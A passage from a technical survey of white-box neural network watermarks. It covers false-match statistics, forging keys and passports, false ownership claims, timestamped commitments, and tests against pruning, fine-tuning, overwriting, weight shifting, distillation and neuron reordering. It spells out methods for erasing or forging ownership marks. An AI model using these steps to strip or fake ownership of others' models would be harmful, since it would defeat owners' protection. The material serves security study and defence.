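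A loose threshold is the cautious choice for measuring removal because it makes an attack harder. An attack on Uchida's mark succeeds only if it pushes the bit error rate above 43.86%. But when an owner uses the watermark to accuse someone of theft, a loose threshold makes a false accusation more likely. An owner who checked 1,000 unrelated networks at this threshold would expect to accuse about 70 of them.

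Yan and colleagues also rescale their results so that every scheme's threshold becomes 50%, which means their figures are not the actual percentages of wrong bits. For example, if the bits read from Uchida's watermark match only by chance, the rescaled figure is 57%.

### When the bits are not fair coins

The coin model is well founded for Uchida's random key because the randomness comes from the key. If the owner draws every entry of X from a normal distribution without looking at the suspect network, then for any fixed list of weights w, however structured, each row's sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other rows. The measurements in *SoK* agree with this. The 5% threshold for Uchida's scheme was 57.98% matching bits on CIFAR-10 and 58.17% on ImageNet, and fair coins would give 58.2%.

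But this is an average over many possible keys, and an owner has only one. If several suspect networks resemble one another, perhaps because their developers all started from the same public network, a key that matches one of them by chance will match them all.

Marks that use no random matrix have less protection against false matches. Normalization scales usually start training at 1, and in an unmarked network most of them may well stay positive. A verifier who reads their signs directly would get nearly all ones, so a message of all ones would match almost perfectly. Bits can also be correlated, for instance when several entries of a hidden state respond to the same feature of a secret picture. Suppose the 128 bits fall into 32 groups of four, and each group is always entirely right or entirely wrong. The reading then has only 32 independent outcomes, and it passes if at most six groups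 are wrong. The chance of a false match rises from one in a trillion to one in 3,700.

*ActiveMark* (2025), a scheme for large image models, allows for lopsided coins. It replaces one half with r, the chance that a bit from an unmarked network agrees with the message:

P = Σⱼ C(n, j)(1 − r)ʲ rⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k.

If r is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the chance for 128 bits and 25 errors rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁷, more than 600,000 times as high. The formula still assumes independent bits, so it would not account for the groups of four.

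Testing on unmarked networks catches both problems, because the verifier counts how often such networks pass. If matches were fair coin flips, the frontier-stitching mark's 5% threshold would be 58%, but *SoK* measured 53% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet. Part of the reason is that this mark checks whether a network gives correct answers to slightly altered pictures, so an honest developer who trains a network to withstand such alterations also makes it look marked. For DeepSigns, the activation mark, the thresholds on the same datasets were 52.5% and 58.5%, so an owner can't reuse one dataset's threshold for another.

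Thirty networks are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of one in twenty, but far too few for one in a million. Even if none of the 30 passed, the true rate could be almost 10%. A fitted curve can estimate lower rates, but nobody can check those estimates. For an accusation, it seems sensible to compute the binomial threshold, measure another threshold on unmarked networks, and use the stricter of the two. The unmarked networks should include some with the same design, type of training data and public starting point as the suspect model.

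### Solving for the key

These calculations assume that the accuser fixed the key before seeing the suspect network's weights. An accuser who chooses the key afterward can pick one that extracts any message they want from those weights.

The small network has w = (1, 2, −1), and the owner's key reads 0110. Suppose a forger wants 1010, one of the two messages that no weights could produce with the owner's key. The forger can start from any rows, even the owner's, and reverse the signs of those that give the wrong bit:

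| Starting row | Sum | Wanted bit | Forged row | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | −1 | 1 | (−1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | (−2, −1, 0) | −4 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 3 | 1 | (0, 2, 1) | 3 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | 0 | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 |

The forged key extracts 1010 from the unchanged network with no errors. If the starting rows come from a normal distribution, a reversed row looks as random as the original. A verifier might notice that some of the forger's sums lie close to zero, whereas training pushes the owner's sums well away from it. The forger can fix that by adding a small multiple of w to every row that should give a 1 and subtracting it from every row that should give a 0.

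Yao, Song and Jin (2025) tested this forgery on ResNet-18 in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*. They picked a random message, froze the network and trained only a key to extract that message. The forged key extracted every bit correctly on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every bit also matched under a newer scheme that adds noise to the weights and takes a majority vote over several readings. A strict threshold can't stop this forgery because the match is perfect.

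### Forged passports

Passports are supposed to prevent such forgery by making the network fail without the right key. Fan and colleagues offered a proof that they do, but it relied on their experimental finding that forged passports ruin accuracy. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that forged passports need not ruin accuracy.

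They first checked that other settings also give good accuracy. They took a ResNet-18 with one passport layer, gave the layer's 64 scales random signs and retrained the network on all the data. Accuracy stayed close to the original 94.70%, although only about 60% of the final signs matched the owner's.

The attack uses only a small part of the data, because a thief would not normally have all of it. The thief has the network's weights but lacks the passport, and the missing scales show where the passport layers were. The thief replaces those layers with ordinary normalization layers, with every scale at 1 and every shift at 0. Training these scales directly works badly on little data, because they rarely change sign. The attack therefore passes each layer's scales through a small fully connected network with two layers, which can change them all together, and adds its output to the scales.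 Training adjusts the scales, the shifts and these small networks, and leaves the stolen weights unchanged.

| Stolen network | Passport layers | Thief's data | Accuracy with the owner's passport | Accuracy after forging | Signs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 10% of the training set | 88.88% | 88.20% | 80% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10% of the training set | 94.89% | 94.94% | 25% |
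| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 18 | 10% of the training set | 94.81% | 92.11% | 47% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10,000 images not used in training | 93.12% | 92.17% | 92% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 10 | 10% of the training set | 55.43% | 47.85% | not given |

Chen and colleagues summarize the loss as less than 2%, which is true for some of these networks but clearly not on Caltech-256, a set of pictures in 256 categories. They also treat a forgery as better when more of its signs differ from the owner's. An unrelated passport should differ in about half the signs, so differences of 25% and 92% are both suspicious. With one passport layer, 48 of the forger's 64 signs agree with the owner's. Random signs would agree that often only once in 26,000 tries, so the forgery would be evidence for the owner.

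The attack also produces scales rather than a passport. If the verifier insisted on seeing a passport, the forger would have to solve a set of linear equations, one for each channel. This should be possible whenever the passport has more free numbers than the layer has channels, as it usually does, so requiring a passport makes forging harder but doesn't prevent it.

Chen and colleagues extended the method to three schemes without passports, this time also training the marked layer to produce a signature they had chosen. All three networks returned the new signature without errors. Accuracy fell from 90.11% to 89.77% for Uchida's scheme, from 91.30% to 91.15% for DeepSigns, and from 54.98% to 54.37% for Liu, Weng and Zhu's scheme, which reads only the largest weights. That last scheme has no secret matrix to solve for, and Yao and colleagues found that random messages matched it only 51%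 to 53% of the time. It therefore resists forgery only if the forger cannot retrain part of the network.

### Accusing an honest developer

A forger who solves for a key needs the network first, but a dishonest accuser can prepare a claim against a network that does not exist yet. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on three black-box watermarks, one active watermark that alters a service's answers, and two fingerprints.

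A false accuser trains a network on data similar to what the victim will use, then slightly changes 100 pictures until the network misclassifies them. Other networks often misclassify such pictures too. To make this more likely, the accuser trains between two and ten helper networks and adjusts the pictures until those networks also misclassify them. The accuser then registers the pictures and the wrong answers in advance as evidence of ownership. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the helpers' training.

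On CIFAR-10, an unrelated network with a different design and different training data gave the registered wrong answers 94.3% of the time. Under one well-known scheme, 29% would have been enough to judge it stolen, a threshold halfway between the scores of unrelated and copied networks. Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, scored 68.4% against a threshold of 42.4%. The false claims beat the halfway threshold for all six schemes, and most of them also beat a stricter threshold set at the lowest score among real copies. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar false claims against fingerprints, using pictures altered by a simple standard method.

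Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not test their attack on weight-based marks. It should not carry over directly, because separately trained networks have no common order of neurons, so a key fitted to one should extract noise from another. Networks with a common ancestor are an exception. An accuser could fit a key to the weights of a popular public network, register the key, and later claim ownership of networks that other people adapt from that public network. The verifier can expose this by applying the same key to the public network.

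### Registering the key in advance

The standard remedy for forged keys is a timestamped commitment. Before releasing the network, the owner runs the key, the message, the network and the owner's name together through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the code or find a different file with the same code. The owner publishes the code where a trusted party records the date, and reveals what was hashed only in a dispute. If a thief solves for a key after taking the network, the thief's commitment will have a later date.

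Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes forging ineffective, which is right as long as the owner registers before the theft. However, they knew of no existing model with such a timestamp, and if the owner has not registered, the thief can do so first.

A registration date doesn't prevent false claims, because a false accuser can register early too. They can also register many random keys and later reveal only the one that matches. At a false-alarm rate of 7%, 15 keys would produce about one match on average against any given network. At a rate of one in a trillion, a million keys would have only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a match. The verifier should therefore ask how many keys the accuser registered and multiply the false-alarm rate by that number.

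Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge guard against false claims by training several independent networks and rejecting any evidence that fits those too. The judge could also choose the secret inputs or, for a weight-based mark, draw the matrix X for the owner before training. Honest developers could defend themselves by training their networks to resist altered pictures. In one test on CIFAR-10, this cut the false match from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the 29% threshold. It also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

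### Deriving the message from the key

Requiring the message to be the hash of the key also prevents a forger from choosing the message. The forger can't reverse a row of the key to correct one bit, because the new key would produce a completely different message. The forger can only try one key after another.

The threshold must also account for forgers who can try many keys. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a false match is ample protection against coincidence, but a forger who could test a million keys a second would find a match for the 128-bit message in about 12 days. At a threshold that lets 7% of readings pass, the forger would need about 15 tries. *ChainMarks* (2025) builds its keys from a chain of hashes and sets its threshold from a chosen limit on the chance that a guess succeeds. For one ResNet-18, a limit of 10⁻⁷ required only 14 matches out of 100, because guesses rarely matched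 at all.

Yao and colleagues' scheme, NeuralMark, uses the hash as both the message and the filter that selects which weights will carry it. The owner draws a random key matrix and hashes it to get a 256-bit message. The owner then writes the message repeatedly alongside the list of weights, keeps the weights next to a 1, and repeats this on the weights kept. With 16 weights and the message 1010, the first round keeps the odd positions and the second keeps positions 1, 5, 9 and 13. A rival with the message 0110 keeps positions 3, 6, 11 and 14 after two rounds, so the two have no weights in common. This separation is meant mainly to protect the mark from overwriting.

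NeuralMark uses four rounds of filtering for image classifiers, which leaves about a sixteenth of the layer's weights. It averages these into a shorter list and embeds the message with the key matrix, as in Uchida's scheme. On CIFAR-100, a marked ResNet-18 reached 76.34% accuracy, compared with 76.23% without the mark. The verifier accepts a claim only if enough bits match and the message is the hash of the key.

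The required match is 88.28%, or 226 of the 256 bits. Yao and colleagues put the chance of reaching this by forgery below 2⁻¹²⁸. The binomial tail for 226 matches is about 2⁻¹²⁶, and getting below 2⁻¹²⁸ would take 227 matches, but the difference is too small to help a forger.

In the forging test, false marks matched 48.56% of the bits on CIFAR-10 and 49.41% on CIFAR-100, about what guessing should give. The test used only ten random marks on each dataset and included no search for a better one. The case for the scheme therefore rests on the calculation and the strength of the hash function, and both seem sound if the forger leaves the network unchanged.

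A thief who can modify the network can pick a key, hash it and train the resulting message into the stolen copy. The copy may then contain two readable marks, the owner's and the thief's. Yao and colleagues argue that the owner can still produce a version with only the owner's mark, while the thief has no version with only the thief's. This settles the dispute unless the thief first removes the owner's mark.

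## Testing the mark against pruning, retraining and distillation

Anyone can destroy a mark by setting every weight to zero, but this also makes the network useless. A robustness test therefore has to measure how much accuracy a thief must give up to make the mark unreadable.

### Plotting bit errors against lost accuracy

The owner applies one kind of change to a marked network at increasing strength. For pruning, strength is the share of weights set to zero. For further training, it is the number of passes through the data, or the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. For overwriting, it is how much the thief's new message counts in the training objective. After each change, the owner reads the mark, measures the network's accuracy, and plots the mark's bit error rate against the accuracy lost.

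The mark fails if any point on the plot combines a BER above the owner's limit with a loss of accuracy that a thief would accept. How much loss a thief would accept is a matter of judgment. In *SoK*, Lukas and colleagues set the limit at five percentage points, which is a lot for a commercial model. They also point out that a network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, can forget one class completely and lose only about 0.1 points of overall accuracy, so the owner should also check each class separately.

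Test results also depend on the settings each side uses. A scheme might fail only because the owner embedded the mark too weakly, or survive only because the thief chose a poor learning rate. Lukas and colleagues tried several settings for each side and scored every pairing as zero if the attack failed and as the stolen copy's accuracy if it succeeded. They then gave the owner the setting that kept the thief's best score lowest, so a scheme counted as broken only if the thief could defeat all of the owner's settings.

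### Pruning single weights

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. Engineers do this to make networks smaller, so a mark may have to survive pruning even when nobody is trying to remove it. The layer keeps its shape, so the verifier can apply the key as before.

In the small network, the outgoing weights are (1, 2, −1) and the key gives the message 0110. Setting the −1 to zero changes the four sums from −1, 4, 3 and −2 to −1, 4, 4 and −1, and setting the 1 to zero changes them to −2, 2, 3 and −1. Neither cut changes the message. Setting the 2 to zero gives 1, 2, −1 and −2, which flips two bits, but this cut also does the most harm to the network. For the input (1, 1), it changes the output from 3 to −1, while removing the −1 changes it to 5 and removing the 1 changes it to 2.

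Uchida and colleagues pruned a layer of 36,864 weights that carried a 256-bit watermark. Every bit was correct after they removed the smallest 65% of the weights, and only two were wrong after they removed 80%. The embedding penalty rose faster when they removed weights at random or started with the largest than when they started with the smallest.

The mark lasts because each bit is the sign of a sum over 576 averaged weights, each multiplied by a random number from the key. Pruning small weights changes the sum little because they contribute little to it. Random pruning mostly shrinks the sum without changing its sign. Removing half the weights at random, for example, halves the sum on average. The sums also start far from zero. The penalty left after embedding was about 0.0005. If this is an average per bit, as it appears to be, it corresponds to a sum about 7.6 away from zero, on the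 side that gives the correct bit.

Uchida and colleagues compared their results with the amounts that engineers had pruned from two well-known image classifiers, which ranged from 16% to 78% of the weights in a convolutional layer. The comparison is enough to show that the mark stays readable after ordinary compression. They didn't report the accuracy of the pruned networks, so their results don't show how much accuracy a thief would lose by pruning more heavily to remove the mark.

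Yao and colleagues tested NeuralMark, their scheme that uses a hash of the key to select which weights carry the mark, by setting random weights in the marked layer of a ResNet-18 to zero. They also tested a version that does not average the selected weights. Before pruning, the marked network had an accuracy of 76.34% on CIFAR-100. The scheme allows a bit error rate of up to 11.7%.

| Weights set to zero | Accuracy, with averaging | BER, with averaging | Accuracy, without averaging | BER, without averaging |
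|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69.86% | 0% | 71.82% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 43.88% | 0.8% | 57.50% | 21.5% |
| 80% | 9.85% | 0.8% | 16.14% | 30.1% |

With averaging, every bit is still correct when the network has lost more than six points of accuracy. Without averaging, the bit error rate (BER) passes the limit when between 40% and 60% of the weights have been pruned, and by then the network is probably not worth using either. A thief would do better to prune the smallest weights, which reduces accuracy less than random pruning, although it also disturbs the mark less.

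In the same tests, the scheme by Liu, Weng and Zhu, which reads only the largest weights, resisted pruning poorly. Yao and colleagues suggest that the mark depends on a few important weights and is damaged when they are lost. Liu, Weng and Zhu had expected this dependence to make the mark hard to remove.

RIGA, the scheme with a learned reader, seems even more resistant to pruning. Wang and Kerschbaum could prune up to 99% of the weights in their digit and face networks without losing the message. In the review network, 95% pruning raised the BER to about 20%, but accuracy had already dropped to around 40%. Pruning the largest weights first made little difference to the digit and face marks. A layer with 1% of its weights left holds little information, though, so the reader may be producing the message largely from its own weights. Running the reader on unmarked networks pruned the same way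 would show whether it is.

### Pruning whole channels

Channel pruning removes a neuron or channel together with all its weights. It is popular because a layer with fewer channels runs faster on ordinary hardware, whereas setting scattered weights to zero often brings no gain in speed. But channel pruning also changes the shape of the layer. If a thief removes the third neuron of the small network, two outgoing weights remain, but each row of the key has three numbers, so the verifier can't multiply the key by the weights.

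In Uchida's scheme, the effect of removing a channel depends on which layer it came from. The scheme averages the marked layer's weights over its output channels, so removing one of those changes the averages but not how many there are. Removing a channel from the preceding layer takes an input away from the marked layer, which with 3 × 3 kernels cuts the number of averaged weights from 576 to 567. A verifier who dropped the last nine columns of the key to match would multiply every weight after the missing nine by the wrong number. A verifier who knew where the missing weights had been could insert nine zeros there, and the mark should then be about as readable as after ordinary pruning.

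Most published pruning tests leave layers the same size, so they don't show what a verifier should do with a layer that has shrunk. Uchida et al. and Yao et al. removed individual weights. Lukas et al. tested fine-pruning, which removes rarely active neurons and then trains the network further, but *SoK* describes the removal as setting those neurons' activations to zero, which doesn't change the layer's size.

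### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training the stolen network further, on its original task or a new one. It is probably the most common change people make to a network they got from someone else, with or without permission.

Uchida and colleagues found no wrong bits after a second round of training on CIFAR-10, and none after moving a marked network from Caltech-101, a set of pictures in 101 categories, to CIFAR-10. In the first test, the penalty rose from 0.0005 to 0.0009, so a typical sum fell from about 7.6 to 7.1. In the second, a typical sum fell from about 5.1 to 4.2. The new training changes the weights, but the task doesn't involve the key, so there is no particular reason for the sums to be pushed toward zero.

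A thief can try to remove the mark by retraining at a higher learning rate, which moves the weights further. Wang and Kerschbaum doubled the learning rate every ten passes through the data. At moderately high rates, accuracy dropped after each doubling and then partly recovered, while the BER hardly changed. They also tried REFIT, a removal method that starts with a much higher learning rate and gradually lowers it. By the time more than 15% of the mark's bits were wrong, the digit network's accuracy had fallen to about 10% and the face-gender network's to about 50%, no better than guessing. At the lowest starting rate they tried, the BER never reached 15%.

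Yao and colleagues' comparison covers fine-tuning and overwriting on the same task. They moved a ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and trained it for 100 passes through the data. The table gives the bit error rate of the owner's mark after three attacks.

| Scheme | All layers fine-tuned | Only marked layer and classifier fine-tuned | Overwritten by a mark 1,000 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
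| NeuralMark | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uchida's random key | 0% | 14.1% | 46.1% |
| Largest weights only | 0% | 5.9% | 50.4% |
| Majority vote over noisy readings | 0% | 14.5% | 40.6% |

Training only the marked layer and the final classifier does more damage to the mark because the marked layer does most of the adapting. Yao and colleagues count this attack as a failure because it reduces accuracy. But against Uchida's scheme, it succeeded by the five-point rule, since accuracy fell only from 93.29% to 89.35% and the BER passed their limit of 11.7%. They made that limit very strict to stop forgers who can try many keys. An unrelated network would match 220 of 256 bits less than once in 10³⁰ tries, so an owner who had registered the key in advance would still have an overwhelming case.

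Researchers often give newer schemes much easier tests. In *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) generate a sequence with the formula xₙ₊₁ = 3.9xₙ(1 − xₙ). Starting from 0.5, the next values are 0.975, 0.095 and 0.335. They add a scaled-down version of the sequence to the weights of one layer and report that the mark remains detectable after fine-tuning on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. To read the mark, the verifier searches for the formula settings that best fit the suspect network. Because this search tries many settings, an accuser would also need to run it on unrelated networks and show that it finds no comparable fit.

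### Overwriting

In an overwriting attack, the thief embeds a second message to try to destroy the first. The thief has to guess the watermarking scheme, and it helps to guess the layer too. Uchida and colleagues briefly tested this by embedding another 256 bits in layers of three sizes. The second message flipped 30.9% of the original bits in a layer with 576 averaged weights, 8.6% in one with 1,152, and 0.4% in one with 2,304.

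This pattern arises because the thief's training disturbs the owner's bits more when the two keys overlap more. Each row of a key is a direction in a space with one dimension for every averaged weight, and the thief's 256 random rows span 256 of those dimensions. On average, the part of an owner's row that lies within those 256 dimensions accounts for 256/576, or 44%, of the row's squared length in the smallest layer, 22% in the middle one and 11% in the largest. Even the worst of these results leaves good evidence, because an unrelated network has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 79 or fewer of the 256 bits wrong.

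A thief who learns more about the mark can attack it more effectively. In *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) showed that Uchida's method changes the statistical distribution of the weights, revealing that a mark is present and how many bits it has. They used this information to remove the mark by overwriting it. They also showed mathematically that the embedding method itself causes the change, so an owner can't avoid it just by choosing a better random key.

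In their later tests of RIGA, Wang and Kerschbaum gave the thief the original training data and the location of the mark, and had the thief write a new message with a new key in every pass through the data. This should do far more damage than writing a single message, since three sets of 256 rows are enough to span all 576 dimensions. Uchida's mark disappeared. DeepSigns, which reads activations on secret inputs, kept its mark, and RIGA's BER stayed at zero even when the new messages were twice as long. Wang and Kerschbaum suspect that the keys of these two schemes are too complex for a random key to resemble them. The DeepSigns mark probably also survived because the thief doesn't know which inputs are used to read it.

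The strength of the new mark matters as much as its length. Yao and colleagues measured a bit error rate of 1.6% for the majority-vote scheme after a thief embedded a new mark as strong as the owner's, 6.3% when the new mark was 100 times as strong, and 43.4% at 1,000 times. The network's accuracy on its new task, CIFAR-100, fell only from 72.97% to 70.73%. Training can embed a very strong second mark with little loss of accuracy for the same reason that it could embed the first.

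Raising the learning rate also helps the thief. When the network was retrained on CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.01 brought the majority-vote scheme's BER to 39.9%, with accuracy still at 91.76%. About one unrelated network in 1,400 would match the mark that well, so the match is weak evidence of theft. At the same rate, NeuralMark's BER was 7.8%, within its limit, and accuracy was about two points lower than before. A rate of 0.1 pushed NeuralMark's BER past its limit but made the network unusable.

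NeuralMark survives when a thief embeds a new mark because the thief's hash selects different weights from the owner's, so the two messages barely overlap. This protection depends on the thief following the owner's procedure. A thief who only wants to erase the mark could skip the filter and write to the whole layer, or embed a long series of marks, each with its own hash, until every weight has changed. The published comparison covers only single new marks, so its perfect scores are little evidence that NeuralMark would survive that kind of attack.

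### Subtracting the average channel

Pruning, fine-tuning and overwriting are general methods that make no use of how a particular verifier reads the mark. Lukas and colleagues designed one that does. Uchida's verifier averages the weights over all the output channels, so *SoK* proposes subtracting a multiple of that average from every channel:

Wᵢ′ = Wᵢ − λ₁W̄ − λ₂A.

Here Wᵢ is the block of weights for channel i, W̄ is the average over all channels, and A is random noise. The verifier then finds an average of about (1 − λ₁)W̄. If λ₁ is 1, only noise is left.

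For example, two channels with weights (1, 4) and (3, 0) have the average (2, 2). Subtracting it gives (−1, 2) and (1, −2), which average to (0, 0). The differences between the channels do not change. The network loses accuracy, but fine-tuning restores most of it, and the task does not require the average to return to its marked value. The thief should avoid subtracting too much, because subtracting twice the average (λ₁ = 2) would flip every bit, and a perfectly inverted message is as suspicious as a perfect match.

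Lukas and colleagues call this weight shifting and apply it to every convolutional layer, so the thief doesn't need to know where the mark is. It was the only direct edit in their study that removed Uchida's mark, and it worked on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is worse for the owner than the overwriting results, because the study's threshold for Uchida's scheme was only about 58% matching bits, so a mark that misses it is close to chance.

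### Distilling a new network

Distillation trains a new network on the old one's answers and does not copy the marked weights. If two networks give identical answers and only one carries a mark, a thief who queries either one collects the same training data, so nothing in the copy can depend on which one was queried. Wang and Kerschbaum likewise argue that a white-box mark that leaves a network's behavior unchanged cannot protect it against distillation.

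In practice, marked and unmarked networks give slightly different answers, but this doesn't help the verifier, because the owner's key should extract only noise from a separately trained network. A copy with a different design may not even have a layer of the right shape. But if a thief has the model file and starts training from the stolen weights, that is a form of fine-tuning, whatever the source of the labels, and the mark may well survive it.

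Distillation is a current concern, as the US accusations of September 2026 suggest. The best comparison of its effect on different marks is still *SoK*, which tested eleven schemes for image classifiers, including three white-box marks. These were Uchida's, DeepSigns and DeepMarks, which embeds a message much as Uchida's scheme does but checks it with a correlation score. The thief had a third of the training data for attacks that edit the network, and all of it, but with labels from the stolen network, for attacks that train a new one.

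The table compares the white-box marks with two black-box ones: frontier stitching, which uses slightly altered pictures, and the entangled watermark, which was designed to survive distillation. "Kept" means that the attack either left the mark readable or lowered the model's accuracy by more than five points.

| Attack | All three white-box marks | Frontier stitching | Entangled watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
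| Strong penalty on the weights, then fine-tuning | Kept | Removed on CIFAR-10 only | Removed on CIFAR-10 only |
| Weight shifting | Removed | Removed on ImageNet only | Kept |
| New network, same design | Removed | Removed on CIFAR-10 only | Kept |
| New network, different design | Removed | Removed on CIFAR-10 only | Removed on CIFAR-10 only |
| Transfer learning | Removed | Removed | Removed |

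Transfer learning followed by label smoothing removed all eleven marks on both datasets. In transfer learning, the attacker takes a freely available network trained on another task and fine-tunes it on the stolen network's outputs. Label smoothing then trains the network to make less confident predictions. The best attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they lowered it by at most two points, except against the entangled watermark, where the loss was three.

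Lukas and colleagues also calculated that training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 100 hours on one rented GPU and cost $43, at $0.43 an hour. Transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. They conclude that computing costs would not deter a thief. That is true for this network, but the thief saves only $33, so the theft makes sense only if data or labels are the expensive part. A successful copy needed at least 500,000 pictures for ImageNet or 5,000 for CIFAR-10, though none of them needed labels. Pictures from an unrelated source worked poorly, and on ImageNet the team could not train an accurate copy with them.

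In *SEW*, by contrast, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test a black-box mark mainly against edits to openly released models and leave out distillation. They argue that anyone with enough data and computing power to train a copy would more likely build their own model than take the legal risk. This argument is reasonable when the thief can download the model for free. It is less convincing when the model is closed and its answers are much better than any other training data the thief could get, as in the recent accusations.

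### Marks built to pass into a copy

To survive distillation, a watermark must be in the model's outputs, and the copy must learn it along with the task. Ordinary black-box watermarks often fail to transfer because the network handles the secret inputs separately from all others. A thief who doesn't send those inputs won't collect the unusual outputs that carry the watermark.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and Papernot designed the entangled watermark to close this gap. The owner adds a trigger pattern to pictures from one class and trains the network to label them as another. An extra term in the training objective makes the network's internal features for these pictures overlap with its features for ordinary ones. A copy that learns to handle the ordinary pictures should then tend to pick up the mark too. The table shows that this worked when the thief trained a new network of the same design from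 scratch. *SoK* suggests that the mark sits in low-level features, which transfer learning reuses from another network instead of relearning. The scheme also has a hidden drawback, since the marked network sometimes stopped recognizing a whole class.

DAWN marks the answers rather than the network. The service deliberately gives wrong labels to a small share of queries and records them so the owner can later check whether a suspect model repeats them. If a customer sends nearly the same picture again, the service tries to recognize it and repeat the false label. Lukas and colleagues got around this by sending several cropped or flipped versions of each picture and averaging the answers. Because DAWN never changes the weights, it does not protect an owner whose model file leaks.

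Papers on more recent designs report better results. Qiu and colleagues describe work that makes a network more confident about its marked inputs, which helps the mark survive copying. *ComMark* (2025) reports that its black-box mark survives distillation when the thief uses different data, a different network design, or both, but its fine-tuning test is much gentler because it updates only the last layer. Owners of language models can also put a statistical pattern into the generated text. A model trained on that text may reproduce the pattern, though a thief can paraphrase the text before training on it.

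### Why direct edits looked like a minor threat

By 2022, many researchers believed that white-box marks could withstand the known ways of editing a stolen network. According to Yan and colleagues, they reasoned that pruning would have to remove so many weights to erase the mark that the network would become useless, and that fine-tuning needed data and computing power. They also thought that overwriting required knowledge of the scheme and usually failed against newer schemes. Distillation did remove the mark, but the thief had to train a new network.

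Lukas and colleagues reported two exceptions. Weight shifting removed all three white-box marks with a modest amount of fine-tuning, and reordering the neurons removed the DeepSigns mark without reducing accuracy. In both cases the attacker first considered how the verifier reads the mark. Most designers had tested their schemes only against methods developed for other purposes, such as making networks smaller or adapting them to new tasks.

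Yan and colleagues point out that the verifiers also assumed the suspect network still had its original structure. The usual plot of bit errors against lost accuracy does not reveal this weakness. Researchers produce the plot by strengthening an attack until the network breaks, but a change that preserves every output causes no loss of accuracy, however many watermark bits it flips.

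## Testing the mark against reordered and rescaled neurons

A thief who has the model file can reorder the neurons in every layer, rescale them and, in many networks, flip their signs. These changes require no training data or knowledge of the watermark, and they leave the network's outputs the same.

### The matrix form

Without biases, a layer and the one after it compute

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x).

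Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. The thief picks a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and a diagonal matrix D with one positive factor per neuron. The new weights are

W₁′ = PDW₁ and W₂′ = W₂D⁻¹P⁻¹.

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so ReLU(PDW₁x) = PD ReLU(W₁x). The next layer multiplies this by D⁻¹P⁻¹, which cancels PD.

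The table applies this to the small network. "Reordered" puts the neurons in the order third, first, second. "Rescaled" multiplies the first neuron's outgoing weight by 5 and divides its incoming weights by 5, so its entry in D is 1/5.

| Change | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Key's four sums | Message | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1), (−1, 3), (1, 1) | 1, 2, −1 | −1, 4, 3, −2 | 0110 | 3 |
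| Reordered | (1, 1), (2, −1), (−1, 3) | −1, 1, 2 | −2, −1, 4, 3 | 0011 | 3 |
| Rescaled | (0.4, −0.2), (−1, 3), (1, 1) | 5, 2, −1 | 3, 12, 3, −6 | 1110 | 3 |
| Both | (1, 1), (0.4, −0.2), (−1, 3) | −1, 5, 2 | −6, 3, 12, 3 | 0111 | 3 |

Reordering the neurons makes two of the four bits wrong, and rescaling them makes one wrong. Doing both also makes only one wrong, but this is due to chance because the message is so short. With 100 bits or more, a random mixture of changes should make about half of them wrong.

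In a real network, a thief who reorders and rescales neurons must also move and scale each neuron's bias and stored normalization statistics. In a convolutional layer, the thief moves whole kernels. Residual networks such as ResNet have shortcuts that add one layer's output to a later layer's, channel by channel, so the thief must use the same order and scaling factors for both layers. Li, Wang and Liew (2023) worked through these cases in *Linear Functionality Equivalence Attack against Deep Neural Network Watermarks*. Their attack took 11 seconds on a ResNet-34 and did not reduce its accuracy. Pruning followed by fine-tuning took 418 seconds to do similar damage to the marks and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

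ReLU rules out rescaling by a negative factor, but a thief can still flip the signs of a neuron's weights if a normalization layer comes before the ReLU. That layer computes γ(w·x + b − μ)/σ + β. If the thief reverses the signs of w, b, μ and γ, the fraction and γ both change sign and their product stays the same. For example, suppose the small network's first neuron had a normalization layer with γ = 1, σ = 1 and no shifts. Its sum for the input (1, 1) is 1. With incoming weights (−2, 1) and γ = −1, the sum is −1 and the result is again 1. Layers that use tanh do not allow rescaling, but they allow sign flips even without normalization. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing both the incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

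Li and colleagues also argue that reordering and positive rescaling are the only linear changes that work for every ReLU layer. Adding one neuron's sum to another's, for instance, loses information whenever ReLU sets one of them to zero. Their analysis leaves out the flips that normalization allows. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) lists further changes that work for transformers, the networks behind language models.

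### Nine schemes tested

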